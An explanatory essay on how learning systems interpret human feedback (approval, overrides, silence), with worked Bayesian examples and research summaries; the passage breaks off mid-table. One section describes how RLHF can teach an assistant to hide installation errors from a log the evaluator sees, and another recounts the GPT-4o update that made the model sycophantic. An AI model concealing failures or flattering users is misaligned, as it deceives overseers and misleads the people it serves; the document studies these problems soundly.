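# How a learner interprets human feedback before it has data, and how a wrong first interpretation can fix mistaken preferences

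## Why feedback has to be interpreted before it can teach anything

Some AI systems learn what to do by acting, observing how a person reacts, and adjusting, so nobody has to specify the goal in full beforehand. This appeals to engineers because people often find it easier to judge a result than to specify what they want. But the system has to interpret each reaction. If it takes a nod for consent, or quiet for contentment, it relies on an assumption about the person, and it needs some such assumption before the first reaction arrives.

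Suppose an office assistant program files incoming documents in shared folders. It puts a contract under "Legal", and the user does nothing. She may have checked and been satisfied, seen a mistake but decided that one misplaced file wasn't worth the trouble, or been in a meeting and never looked. The program still has to decide where to file the next contract. Even ignoring her silence is an interpretation, because it assumes she is equally likely to stay silent whether the folder was right or wrong.

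A *policy* is the rule by which a system picks an action in each situation. A *reward function* gives every course of action a number, higher for better. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes the common textbook setting, in which a designer writes the reward function and the system searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. When a system learns from feedback, the reward function represents what the user wants, and the system has to infer it. The system's beliefs about what the user wants are called the *prior* before a reaction and the *posterior* after it. The system updates these beliefs using a *feedback model* (some papers call it an observation model), which is its assumption about how likely each human reaction is, given what the person wants.

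A person's feedback may be an *explicit approval*, such as a thumbs-up or a "yes"; an *override*, in which she stops, corrects or replaces what the system was doing; or *silence*, when she could have responded but did not.

### One update by hand

Bayes' rule tells a learner how to revise a belief in the light of evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

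odds after the reaction = odds before the reaction × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(reaction if the action was right) / P(reaction if the action was wrong)

The likelihood ratio sets the size and direction of the update. The reaction is evidence for the action if the ratio is above 1 and against it if the ratio is below 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the reaction carries no information.

Suppose the assistant has four folders to choose from and no reason to favour any of them. The chance that "Legal" is right is 25%, or odds of 1 to 3. The assistant chooses "Legal", and the user clicks a thumbs-up. In the feedback model from *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), a person misjudges an action with probability ε. If she judges the action to be right, she gives an explicit reward with fixed probability q. A right action earns approval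 with probability (1 − ε)q and a wrong one with probability εq. The q cancels in the likelihood ratio, leaving (1 − ε)/ε.

With ε = 0.1 the ratio is 9, so one approval raises the odds from 1/3 to 3 and the assistant's confidence in "Legal" from 25% to 75%. A second, independent approval of the same choice would raise the odds to 27, or about 96% confidence. With ε = 0.4 the ratio is 1.5, and one approval raises the confidence to 33%. If the user gives a thumbs-up to everything she sees, the true ratio is 1 and the confidence should stay at 25%. The click is the same in each case, so the assistant's conclusion depends on the ratio it assumed beforehand.

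### The circle of task and meaning

The assistant can't get that number from data on the user's reactions alone. It would have to count how often the user approves right filings and how often wrong ones. To do that, it would already need to know which filings are right, which is what it was supposed to learn from the reactions.

*The Open Vault Challenge* (Grizou, 2019) describes the same chicken-and-egg problem in interfaces that read speech, gestures or brain signals. The interface must decode a user's signals to find out what she intends, but its builders need signals labelled with what she intended to train the decoder.

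Feedback can be completely ambiguous when a learner knows neither the goal nor what the signals mean. *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions*, by Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, gives an example with a simulated agent in a T-shaped world of seven cells. The user wants the agent to reach one end of the crossbar, but the agent does not know which end. After each move she sends one of two signals, and the agent does not know which means "correct" and which means "incorrect". If the agent moves only left and right along the crossbar, it might receive signal A for every left move and signal B for every right move. Then A means "correct" if the goal is the left end and "incorrect" if it is the right end, with B meaning the opposite. Both interpretations fit every observation, and more left and right moves will not show which is true.

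In the trunk of the T, by contrast, moving up is correct whichever end the user has in mind, so her feedback there shows the agent what each signal means. It doesn't show where she wants the agent to go, so the agent has to move in both parts of the world to learn both her signals and her goal. The filing assistant has no examples like those in the trunk, where the correct move is known in advance. Grizou and colleagues add that in most settings, including the grid world of their later experiments, no single move has such an unequivocal interpretation.

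Loftin and colleagues rely on a similar starting assumption. Their learner assumes from the start that a reward speaks for an action and a punishment against it. It can then infer a trainer's feedback strategy (her habit of when to react and when to stay silent) by looking back at situations where explicit feedback has already shown the correct action. Without that assumption, the learner could not use the explicit feedback to identify the correct action, so it could not infer the strategy this way.

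### Where the first assumption comes from

In practice, the developer usually supplies the interpretation. Grizou and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The developer can fix a list of accepted signals and their meanings, as is common in work with robots, or run a calibration session in which the user is told what to do or attend to, so that the instructions determine the right label for each signal. For the brain signals they studied, 30 to 40 minutes of calibration had allowed earlier systems to classify a person's reaction as "correct" or "incorrect" with about 80% accuracy. The survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014) also assumes known signal meanings in most of its discussion, before turning to teachers whose signals are noisy or have no known meaning.

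Earlier training is the other source of a learner's first interpretation. Once Grizou and colleagues' agent has confidently identified one task, it can label all the signals it received along the way and start the next task with a working model of what they mean. The system in *Simultaneous Acquisition of Task and Feedback Models* starts with some known signs and learns new ones. An assistant built on a language model gets expectations about phrases like "no, not like that" from its training text.

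*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) calls this a bootstrapping problem and proposes starting from well-established forms of feedback, such as demonstrations and preference labels, then extending the "vocabulary" step by step. This seems sensible, but it only moves the initial assumption to an earlier stage. Algorithms that learn the task and the meaning of the signals together also need an initial assumption. Grizou and colleagues give theirs a finite list of possible tasks and assume that every signal has one of two meanings.

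### Reactions as choices: the standard form

If somebody has to write down a feedback model in advance, a general template helps. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed one that covers a wide range of reactions, from pressing an off switch to giving an instruction in words. They treat each reaction as a choice from a set of options, the *choice set*. Each option stands for a way the robot could behave, and the person tends to choose the option whose behaviour she values most:

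P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / [sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over all options c′ in the choice set]

Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for. Jeon and colleagues call the link from options to behaviours the *grounding function*. The learner computes P(c) under each reward function it considers possible, then uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each reward function.

The parameter β (beta) describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she picks at random. As β grows she approaches a perfect chooser, and a negative β describes someone who favours the worse option. To see what it does, go back to the thumbs-up, let the only alternative be a thumbs-down, and suppose that a right filing is worth one unit more than what the user expected and a wrong one a unit less. Starting again from 25%:

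| β | P(approval if right) | P(approval if wrong) | Likelihood ratio | Belief after one approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 11% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 2.7 | 48% |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 55 | 95% |

The row for β = 2.2 gives the same update as ε = 0.1. The formula depends only on the product of β and the reward difference, so a learner that sees a single kind of choice cannot tell a careful person with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences.

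Jeon and colleagues derive this formula from the idea that people settle for options that are good enough. They assume only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by a certain amount on average. The formula above is the maximum-entropy distribution over her choices under that constraint, meaning the one that assumes the least beyond it. A larger average shortfall gives a smaller β.

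That is a reason to use the formula when we don't know how a person makes choices, but people may not behave as it predicts. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (2022), whose title uses the formula's statistical name, notes that current methods perform much worse when their assumptions about the person are wrong. People make systematic mistakes, such as giving too much weight to whatever they saw last, which a single β cannot represent. β may also change over time. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a person who is still learning to act well. They prove guarantees for some methods of inferring her preferences and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

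People react to what they believe happened, so the reward in the formula also assumes that their beliefs are correct. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), the person judges an observation, which may show only part of what the system did. A user may also approve a half-finished job because she expects it to end well. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) therefore adds the person's estimate of future reward to the reward of the part she has seen, so that a learner can separate her goals from her beliefs.

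### What the person could have done instead

The choice set matters as much as β, because a choice is informative only relative to the alternatives. If the user was in a meeting and silence was her only option, she would have stayed silent with probability 1 whether the folder was right or wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so her silence provides no evidence about the folder. A learner that assumes she was free to intervene will mistakenly treat it as evidence.

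Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, illustrate the error with a shopper who buys expensive peanuts because she notices only the flashy packet. A robot that assumes she compared it with the cheaper, larger packet infers that she likes flashy packaging and paying more. They also simulated such errors in four small grid worlds. The median loss from assuming the wrong choice set, or set of available options, was zero, so many errors did no damage. The worst results came when the robot's assumed set and the person's actual set each contained options the other lacked, and the robot believed she had passed over the best option when it had never been available to her. Losses in these cases could be ten times the maximum in the neighbouring cases, and in the extreme the robot updated towards the opposite of what she wanted.

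All three reactions fit the form. For explicit approval, Jeon and colleagues use the options "reward", which stands for what the robot did, and "punish", which stands for what the person expected it to do. For an override by off switch, the options are "off", which stands for the robot halting where it is, and "do nothing", which stands for the robot carrying on. When the person pushes a robot arm aside, the options are all the pushes she could have given. Silence is the "do nothing" option in the off-switch set, but it isn't an option in the reward-and-punish set.

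If a designer puts approval, override and silence into one set and keeps these meanings, approval and silence both stand for the behaviour the robot chose. The formula then gives them equal probability under every reward function, so silence counts exactly as much as approval. The designer may not have intended that.

### Feedback as a number and feedback as evidence

An older, simpler approach skips the inference. It turns each reaction into a number, say +1 for approval, −1 for disapproval and 0 for silence, and has the system look for the actions with the highest average. This is also a feedback model, even if nobody has written it down as one, because it assumes that the reaction itself is the reward.

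Suppose an assistant has filed twenty contracts under "Legal". The user approved the first five, then took good service for granted and stopped clicking. If silence counts as 0 and approval as 1, "Legal" averages 0.25. The assistant also filed one contract under "Sales", which the user approved by mistake, so "Sales" averages 1. A system that maximises the average switches to "Sales". A learner that treats silence as uninformative and approvals as evidence with an error rate of ε = 0.1 compares five approvals with one, and favours "Legal" by 9⁴ to 1, or 6,561 to 1.

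People seem to use feedback to communicate. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* reports two experiments with a virtual animal-training task, one on isolated actions and one on learners that changed over time. In both, participants' feedback fitted a model of communication about actions better than a model in which the learner maximises reward. Ho, Cushman and colleagues compared the same two hypotheses in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* and also favoured communication. Jeon and colleagues point to studies in which people reward and punish relative to their expectations, so a teacher can praise a beginner's action and not praise the same action a week later.

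Treating feedback as numeric reward can preserve differences of degree that are lost when it is treated as discrete evidence. Loftin and colleagues concede that "great!" may mean more than "good", though their own model ignores the difference. They doubt that it reliably tracks how good the action was, since a burst of feedback may only express frustration. In their online studies, people taught a drawn dog to chase rats that approached from twelve points around the screen, and algorithms that treated feedback as discrete evidence needed less of it than algorithms that treated it as numeric reward. The task was very simple, with one correct direction for each rat and no later consequences, so the result is better evidence of how people use rewards and punishments than of how large the advantage would be in an office.

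## What explicit approval and overrides say

A learner that treats approval as evidence needs a rule for adding up approvals and disapprovals. *Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), supplies a simple one. It assumes that each time the person labels an action "right" or "wrong", the label is correct with a fixed probability C. If Δ (delta) is the number of approvals an action has received minus the number of disapprovals, then:

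P(the action is good) = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

This is the same update as for the thumbs-up, with C in place of 1 − ε and a starting probability of 50%. An approval multiplies the odds by some factor and a disapproval divides them by the same factor, so one cancels the other.

| Assumed accuracy C | Δ = −1 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 3 | Δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 45% | 55% | 65% | 73% |
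| 0.7 | 30% | 70% | 93% | 99% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 90% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

Suppose a developer sets C to 0.7, but the user clicks at random, so her real accuracy is 0.5. Her clicks carry no information about the action, so the learner's belief that it is good should stay at 50% however often she clicks. But after ten clicks on the same action, her approvals and disapprovals will be exactly even only about a quarter of the time. About a third of the time, one will outnumber the other by four or more. The learner will then be about 97% sure or more that the action is good if approvals lead, or that it is bad if disapprovals lead.

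The formula treats each action separately, so several actions can be good in the same situation. When only one action can be right, Griffith and colleagues give each action the weight C^Δ × (1 − C)^(the sum of Δ over the other actions) and scale the weights to add up to 1. With four folders and one approval of "Legal", the weights before scaling are 0.7 for "Legal" and 0.3 for each of the others, so the assistant's confidence in "Legal" is 0.7/1.6, or 44%.

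### How much the assumed accuracy matters

Griffith and colleagues tested the rule with a simulated teacher in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. The learner also received the game's score and combined what it learned from each source. They compared the rule with methods that turn feedback into a number. When the teacher commented on every move and was always correct, the rule scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and the best other method scored 0.58, on a scale where 0 means no better than learning without feedback. When the teacher commented on half the moves and was correct 80% of the time, the rule did better in Frogger (0.22 against 0.09) but worse in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.25).

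Griffith and colleagues then varied the value of C that the learner assumed, using 0.55, 0.8 or 1.0, while the teacher's true accuracy was 0.8. The learner that assumed 0.55 wasted most of the feedback and did about as well as one that had none. The learner that assumed 1.0 learned faster in both games. They warn that too high a value can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare, and recommend the closest overestimate of the true value.

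I would be careful about applying that advice to an office assistant. At C = 1, a single approval makes the learner certain, so one mistaken click has a permanent effect unless other evidence can reverse it. In the games, the score provided that evidence, but the filing assistant has only the user's reactions.

People can also be better teachers than the simulated one. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, by Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 26 volunteers watched videos of Pac-Man being played and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. The learner assumed C = 0.7. With open-ended instructions, the volunteers' feedback led to average scores of 462 and 413 on two boards. A simulated teacher's feedback on the same moves led to 444 and 372, and learning without a teacher to 426 and 354. (The experiment also compared interpretations of the volunteers' silence.)

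The simulated teacher did worse because it knew only one way of winning and marked other good moves as wrong, whereas a person may accept several good strategies. The meaning of a disapproval therefore depends on the teacher's standard, and "this isn't what I would have done" is much weaker criticism than "this was a mistake".

Cederborg and colleagues also point out that a teacher who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. The rule instead treats every label as independent evidence. If the user of the filing assistant wrongly believes that supplier contracts belong under "Legal", she will approve that choice every time, so five approvals contain no more information than one. With C = 0.7, the assistant should then be 70% confident that the choice is right, but the formula makes it 99% confident.

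### More praise than blame

The rule also uses the same C for good and bad actions, but people don't seem to be equally ready to praise and to criticise. Cederborg and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Isbell and colleagues of Cobot, a program that learned from the users of an online chat room. The users gave it more positive than negative reward, and they tended to stop giving positive reward once it appeared to have learned.

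Suppose a generous user approves 95% of right filings and 60% of wrong ones, and disapproves of the rest. Her approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6, so it is weak evidence that a filing is right. Her disapproval has a ratio of 0.05/0.40, or 8 to 1 against the filing. If she has approved a certain kind of filing six times and disapproved of it four times, Δ is 2, and the formula with C = 0.7 gives an 84% probability that this kind of filing is right. If the feedback model uses her actual approval rates and the same starting probability of 50%, the result is 0.4%, because she would rarely disapprove four times in ten if the filings were right.

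Using two accuracies instead of one would fix this example, but the assistant can't measure them from her clicks alone, just as it couldn't measure the single ratio.

People sometimes use reward buttons to encourage a learner, or to comment on something they expect it to do next, rather than to evaluate what it has done. Thomaz and Breazeal gave people a separate button for encouragement. People then used the evaluation button less for that purpose, and the learner did better. This improvement is easy to make because it gives people another way to express themselves without changing the learning algorithm.

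It is harder to say why people stop praising a competent learner. They may get tired of clicking, or they may no longer see anything to praise. If they are just tired, their remaining approvals mean the same as before. But if they praise improvement, the meaning of an approval changes as the learner gets better.

### Praise for getting better

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people judge an action differently depending on how the learner usually behaves. They recruited participants online to train a virtual dog to walk across a grid to a yellow square, as fast as possible and without stepping on green squares. They told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and showed examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them but took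 a detour, and good dogs took the shortest safe path.

After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise and treats), with "do nothing" at 0. Each dog walked the course three times and behaved as its label suggested on the first two walks. On the third, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the feedback on its first step.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
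|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The step was identical in all three groups, but participants tended to praise a dog for it if the dog had been bad and punish the dog otherwise. Reactions to the bad dogs differed statistically significantly from reactions to each of the other groups. Individual reactions varied a lot (the standard deviations were all above 20), so one person's click doesn't reliably show what she was comparing the step with.

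MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback follows the *advantage function*:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from s onward. The advantage is how much better the action is than the learner's usual behaviour.

In the filing example, suppose a contract is worth 0 under "Miscellaneous", 6 under "Clients" and 10 under "Legal". If the assistant nearly always chooses "Miscellaneous", then "Clients" has an advantage of about 6, and the person praises it. Once the assistant learns to choose "Legal", "Clients" has an advantage of about −4, and the person criticizes it. Under the policy-shaping rule, the praise and criticism cancel, and the assistant returns to 50% on "Clients". It should have concluded that "Clients" is better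 than "Miscellaneous" but worse than "Legal".

The function also accounts for fading praise. If the assistant chooses "Legal" half the time and "Miscellaneous" the other half, V is 5 and choosing "Legal" has an advantage of 5. When it chooses "Legal" 90% of the time, the advantage falls to 1. When it always chooses "Legal", the advantage is 0, so the user stops praising the filing even though it is still the best one available.

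The experiment doesn't fit the formula exactly, though. An alright dog that took its usual detour did as well as before, so the advantage of the step was about zero, but participants gave the step −18.3 on average. I suspect they compared it partly with the dog's past behaviour and partly with the shortest path, which their instructions had asked for. If so, a learner that assumes people judge only improvement would make a different mistake from one that assumes they judge only correctness.

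MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm called COACH, based on the advantage function. It makes the last action more likely after positive feedback and less likely after negative feedback, in proportion to the strength of the feedback, and changes nothing without feedback. They prove that COACH reaches a local optimum (a policy that no small change would improve) if the feedback has the assumed form. A small wheeled robot with a camera used COACH to learn five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each.

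The researchers compared the new algorithm with TAMER, an older one that treats feedback as samples of a reward function and picks the action with the highest estimate. They gave a robot running TAMER many quick rewards for staying still when it saw a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, and the trainer gave it one reward. It then drove forward, because the single reward was smaller than the earlier burst and had lowered the estimated value of staying still below that of driving.

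The trainer in the robot tests was one of the researchers, who knew how COACH worked and chose feedback to suit it. The tests are therefore good evidence that a skilled trainer can use fading praise to teach quickly, but weaker evidence about users who don't know the algorithm.

### Approving what seems to have happened

In the cases so far, the person knew what the system did, even if she judged it generously or by a shifting standard. But often she sees only a summary or a result. A user who clicks "allow" when an agent asks for permission may be approving a description of the action.

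Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study how this affects reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. In the version they analyse, people compare two records of a system's behaviour, and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. In their example, an assistant installs software by typing commands. It first installs graphics card drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a programming toolkit that needs them. The person sees only a log. The assistant can run the second installation normally, so that the log records a failure, or add an instruction that hides error messages.

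If the hidden installation fails, the log shows that the drivers were installed and nothing more. The log would look exactly the same if the assistant had stopped after installing the drivers, which the person would mind less than a failed attempt. Call the value of stopping there 0. A visible failure is then worth −5, and a hidden failure is worth −(5 + r), where r is how much the person dislikes having errors hidden from her. If she suspects with probability p that the short log conceals a failure, she values that log at −p(5 + r). She prefers it to the log with the visible failure whenever

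p < 5 / (5 + r)

With r = 5, the threshold is 50%. Suppose her suspicion is 30%. She then values the short log at −3 and the visible failure at −5, so her feedback teaches the assistant to hide failures, even though she dislikes concealment and a hidden failure is really worth −10 to her. If r = 0, she prefers the short log unless she is certain that the assistant hid a failure.

More suspicion doesn't always help. Suppose CUDA is so unlikely to install that the assistant should stop after the drivers. A very suspicious person will mark down the short log even when the assistant stopped honestly. RLHF then teaches the assistant to attempt the installation in full view, because she rates a visible failure above a log she distrusts. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*, meaning that the system gets a worse result in order to make a good impression. They call the other failure *deceptive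 inflation*, where the system looks better than it is. They prove that if each state of the world always produces the same observation, and RLHF favours a policy that isn't the best one, that policy must show at least one of these failures compared with the best policy.

These mathematical results concern an idealised evaluator. The problem arises because standard RLHF treats her judgement as being about what the system did, when she was judging what she believed it did. A shortage of feedback isn't the cause, since the results assume unlimited comparisons.

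### Modelling what the person believes

A natural response is to model her beliefs as well. If she approves because she thinks a robot has grasped a ball, when its hand is only in front of the ball, the learner should conclude that she likes grasping. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, by Lang and Forré, formalises this by describing behaviour as a list of features. The true value of a behaviour is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much she cares about it. Her feedback is the same sum over the features she believes are present.

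One of their examples concerns code with four relevant features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. An evaluator looks at four pieces of code, one of which contains a vulnerability that she misses. Because she never notices a vulnerability, her feedback contains no information about how she feels about them. It is equally consistent with her hating vulnerabilities and with her liking them, so a learner could end up rewarding insecure code without contradicting any of her answers.

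Lang and Forré then add a fifth piece of code with a vulnerability that she does notice. Suppose she gives 4 to the valid code in which she missed the vulnerability, and −6 to valid code in which she noticed one. If the learner knows what she noticed in each case, it can infer from her mistaken approval that validity is worth 4, and from the difference between the ratings that a vulnerability is worth −10. It can then work out that the code she rated 4 should have received −6.

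Lang and colleagues show that a small error in the beliefs the learner assumes the evaluator holds causes only a small error in the inferred values, provided the feedback would identify the values if those beliefs were known exactly. But in some of their examples, several sets of values fit all possible feedback even with the right belief model, and some of those sets lead to very bad policies. For the method to work in general, the evaluator must at least sometimes recognise each kind of fault that matters. For example, an evaluator who can never detect a vulnerability can't teach a system to avoid one through these judgements.

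Lang and Forré prove that a broader belief model can replace the exact one if it can represent everything the exact one can and still leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, with a second version that imitates the evaluator's understanding. This second version could be the same model prompted to think like a human evaluator, or an earlier, less capable copy. They call matching the evaluator's beliefs the most speculative part of their proposal, and they report no experiments. I think the idea is right in principle, but it replaces an assumption about what approval means with a more detailed assumption about what people notice.

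### Thumbs-up data in the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update and published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

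The second, OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, gave more detail. The update combined several changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, including an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. Willison (2025), a blogger who reproduced the explanation, highlighted its next point, that the combined changes had weakened the influence of OpenAI's primary reward signal.

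A thumbs-up shows that a reply pleased someone when she read it. She may not yet know whether the advice was good, and flattery can please her either way. OpenAI remarked that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a thumbs-down is plausibly more informative. In the example of the generous user, the learner went badly wrong by giving praise and criticism equal weight.

The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI tried candidate models on a small share of users and compared them by thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If approval was a poor measure of quality, a test that relied partly on approval would tend to confirm the mistake. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, but the company launched it because the results with users were positive.

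This is the developer's own account, and it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes. The thumbs data probably contributed, but I wouldn't say it caused the episode on its own.

### Overrides and the "good enough" threshold

An override usually takes more effort than a click. If the user of the filing assistant moves a contract from "Legal" to "Sales", her effort suggests that the mistake mattered to her. She has also shown where she wanted the contract.

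Suppose that she steps in after 90% of wrong filings and 5% of right ones, and that each of the four folders starts at 25%. If she only takes the contract out of "Legal", the assistant's confidence in "Legal" falls to 1.8%, and each of the other folders rises to 33%. Suppose instead that she moves it to "Sales", and that when she corrects a real mistake, she picks the right folder 90% of the time and otherwise is equally likely to pick either of the remaining two. "Legal" still falls to 1.8% because she stepped in, but "Sales" rises to 88% because her choice of replacement is evidence of which folder she prefers.

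*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) uses both kinds of information to train robots. A robot that learns only from recordings of an expert performs badly in situations the expert never recorded. An expert could instead label every situation the robot visits, but that is a lot of work. Spencer and colleagues let the robot drive while an expert watches and takes over when necessary.

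They assume that the expert tolerates behaviour as long as it is good enough. Call the lowest acceptable value B, and let Q(s, a) again be the value of action a in situation s. The expert's behaviour then gives the robot constraints on its estimates:

- Q(s, a) ≥ B for an action she lets pass.
- Q(s, a) < B for an action that makes her take over.
- Q(s, her action) ≥ Q(s, any other action) while she is in control.

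The robot looks for estimates that satisfy these inequalities. Spencer and colleagues describe this as learning from both intervention and non-intervention. Their online method updates the robot's estimates as the data arrive, and its average error is guaranteed to approach over time that of the best fixed estimate in hindsight.

Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a driving task, in simulation and with a real vehicle. They report that it learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert control, or about a minute's worth. That is very little data, but the minute counts only the time when the expert was driving, and she also had to watch the rest. The method suits driving around obstacles well because most people would agree about when a car is about to hit something. It is less clear when a filing system or an essay stops being good enough.

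The inequalities lead to more cautious conclusions than the policy-shaping rule. If the expert leaves an action alone, the robot concludes only that its value is at least B, so the action could be excellent or barely tolerable. The robot also can't use the inequalities to tell how strongly she feels, since doubling every value along with B leaves them all true. And it has to assume that she never makes a mistake. If her elbow knocks the steering wheel, the robot has to treat a good action as unacceptable.

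Overrides can have a different meaning in other tasks. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) studies robot arms that people control remotely. It reports that people tend to take over when the robot has trouble entering a *bottleneck*, a part of the task it must get through to succeed, and hand back control once it is through. An override therefore shows where the difficult parts are and how to get through them. The method treats the intervention signal as an implicit reward and gives some examples more weight than others when the robot learns to copy actions.

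Both interpretations may be right for their own tasks, but they differ on what came before the override. Under the threshold interpretation, the robot had just done something unacceptable, while under the bottleneck interpretation, it may have behaved well until it reached a hard part. An office user who takes over whenever a merger agreement arrives may have no complaint about the assistant's earlier filings and may just want to handle mergers herself. A simple rule that counts every override as a penalty would teach the assistant that it had been doing something wrong.

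### When the threshold moves

The value of B isn't a fixed property of a person. She steps in when it seems worth the trouble, which we can write roughly as:

probability that the action is wrong × cost of the mistake > effort of stepping in

Suppose a misfiled contract would waste ten minutes of her time later, and correcting it now takes two. She will step in if she thinks the chance of a mistake is above 20%. If a new version of the software makes each correction take six minutes, she will let a filing pass even when she thinks it is as likely wrong as right, though her opinion of misfiled contracts hasn't changed.

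Trust affects overrides by changing how likely the user thinks the assistant is to be wrong. A user who has watched the assistant make several mistakes might think an odd choice of folder is 50% likely to be wrong. After a month of good service, she might assume the assistant has a reason for the same choice and put the chance at 10%. If a correction takes two minutes, she makes it in the first case but not in the second. The assistant sees her accept a choice she used to override and may conclude that her preferences have changed.

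With a softer threshold, we can see how much these changes matter. Suppose the chance of an override is 1 / [1 + exp(β × (Q − B))], so the person can slip. This is the choice formula of Jeon and colleagues with two options, stepping in or doing nothing. Let β = 2, and suppose a correct filing is worth one unit more than the threshold the assistant assumes and an incorrect filing is worth one unit less. The assistant's belief starts at 50%. The last two columns show what it should believe after each reaction if it knows how the person actually behaves.

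| How the person behaves | P(override if right) | P(override if wrong) | Belief after an override | Belief after no override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the assistant assumes | 12% | 88% | 12% | 88% |
| Busy or trusting (B lower by 1.5) | 0.7% | 27% | 2% | 58% |
| Wary (B higher by 1.5) | 73% | 99% | 42% | 98% |
| Looking only half the time | 6% | 44% | 12% | 63% |

An override from a busy or trusting person is stronger evidence than the assistant assumes, because she steps in only when something is clearly wrong. The absence of an override is much weaker evidence than it assumes. With a wary person, an override is weaker evidence and the absence of one is stronger. She overrides most of the correct filings too, so an override should lower the assistant's confidence in a filing only from 50% to 42%. An assistant that lowers it to 12% will unlearn good behaviour during its first weeks with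 a nervous user, when it has the least other evidence to weigh against her reactions.

Inattention is different, because it leaves the meaning of an override unchanged. If she checks a random half of the filings, she overrides half as many right ones and half as many wrong ones, so the ratio between them stays the same. The absence of an override, however, becomes weaker evidence that a filing was right. The meaning of an override does change if her attention depends on the filing. If she opens only the folders that look suspicious, or never checks what the assistant does at night, her overrides reflect her checking habits as well as the assistant's mistakes. Night filings would get no overrides, and the assistant could easily mistake them for its best work.

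Because people take time to react, the learner can also mistake which action the driver objected to. MacGlashan and colleagues put the usual delay in human feedback at 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. Their robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it had made 6 to 24 more decisions by the time a reaction arrived. They assigned feedback to the decision six steps earlier and spread some of the effect over the decisions before it. A car at 50 km/h travels 3 to 11 metres during the same delay. If the learner attributes an override to the action in progress when the driver takes the wheel, it may pick the wrong one, possibly even a correction the car had already begun. A careful driver who knows she needs time to react will also take over early, before the car has done anything unacceptable, and to the learner her caution will look like a higher threshold for acceptable driving.

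These influences are hard to distinguish using only the record of overrides. If a user corrected 10% of the assistant's filings in January and 3% in March, the assistant may have become much more accurate. Or she may be checking 30% as many filings as before, or have decided that small mistakes aren't worth two minutes to fix. What the assistant should infer from fewer corrections is a separate question from whether it should obey the ones she makes.

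## What silence after an action says

As a user corrects the assistant less often, more of its filings get no response. Her readiness to click affects the likelihood ratio for silence, whereas it cancelled out of the ratio for a thumbs-up and left only her error rate. The assistant therefore can't interpret silence without some idea of which filings she normally comments on.

Loftin and colleagues illustrate this with dog training. Trainers commonly give plenty of treats and rarely punish, so a dog that gets no treat has probably done something wrong. But if a trainer only scolds, silence probably means the dog has done something right.

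### Two decisions behind each silence

Their model splits the person's reaction into two decisions. She first judges whether the action was right, with error rate ε as before, and then decides whether to react. If the action seems right to her, she stays silent with probability μ+ (mu-plus) and otherwise rewards it. If it seems wrong, she stays silent with probability μ− (mu-minus) and otherwise punishes it. Together, μ+ and μ− describe her feedback strategy.

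| Reaction | Probability if the action was right | Probability if the action was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ+) | ε(1 − μ+) |
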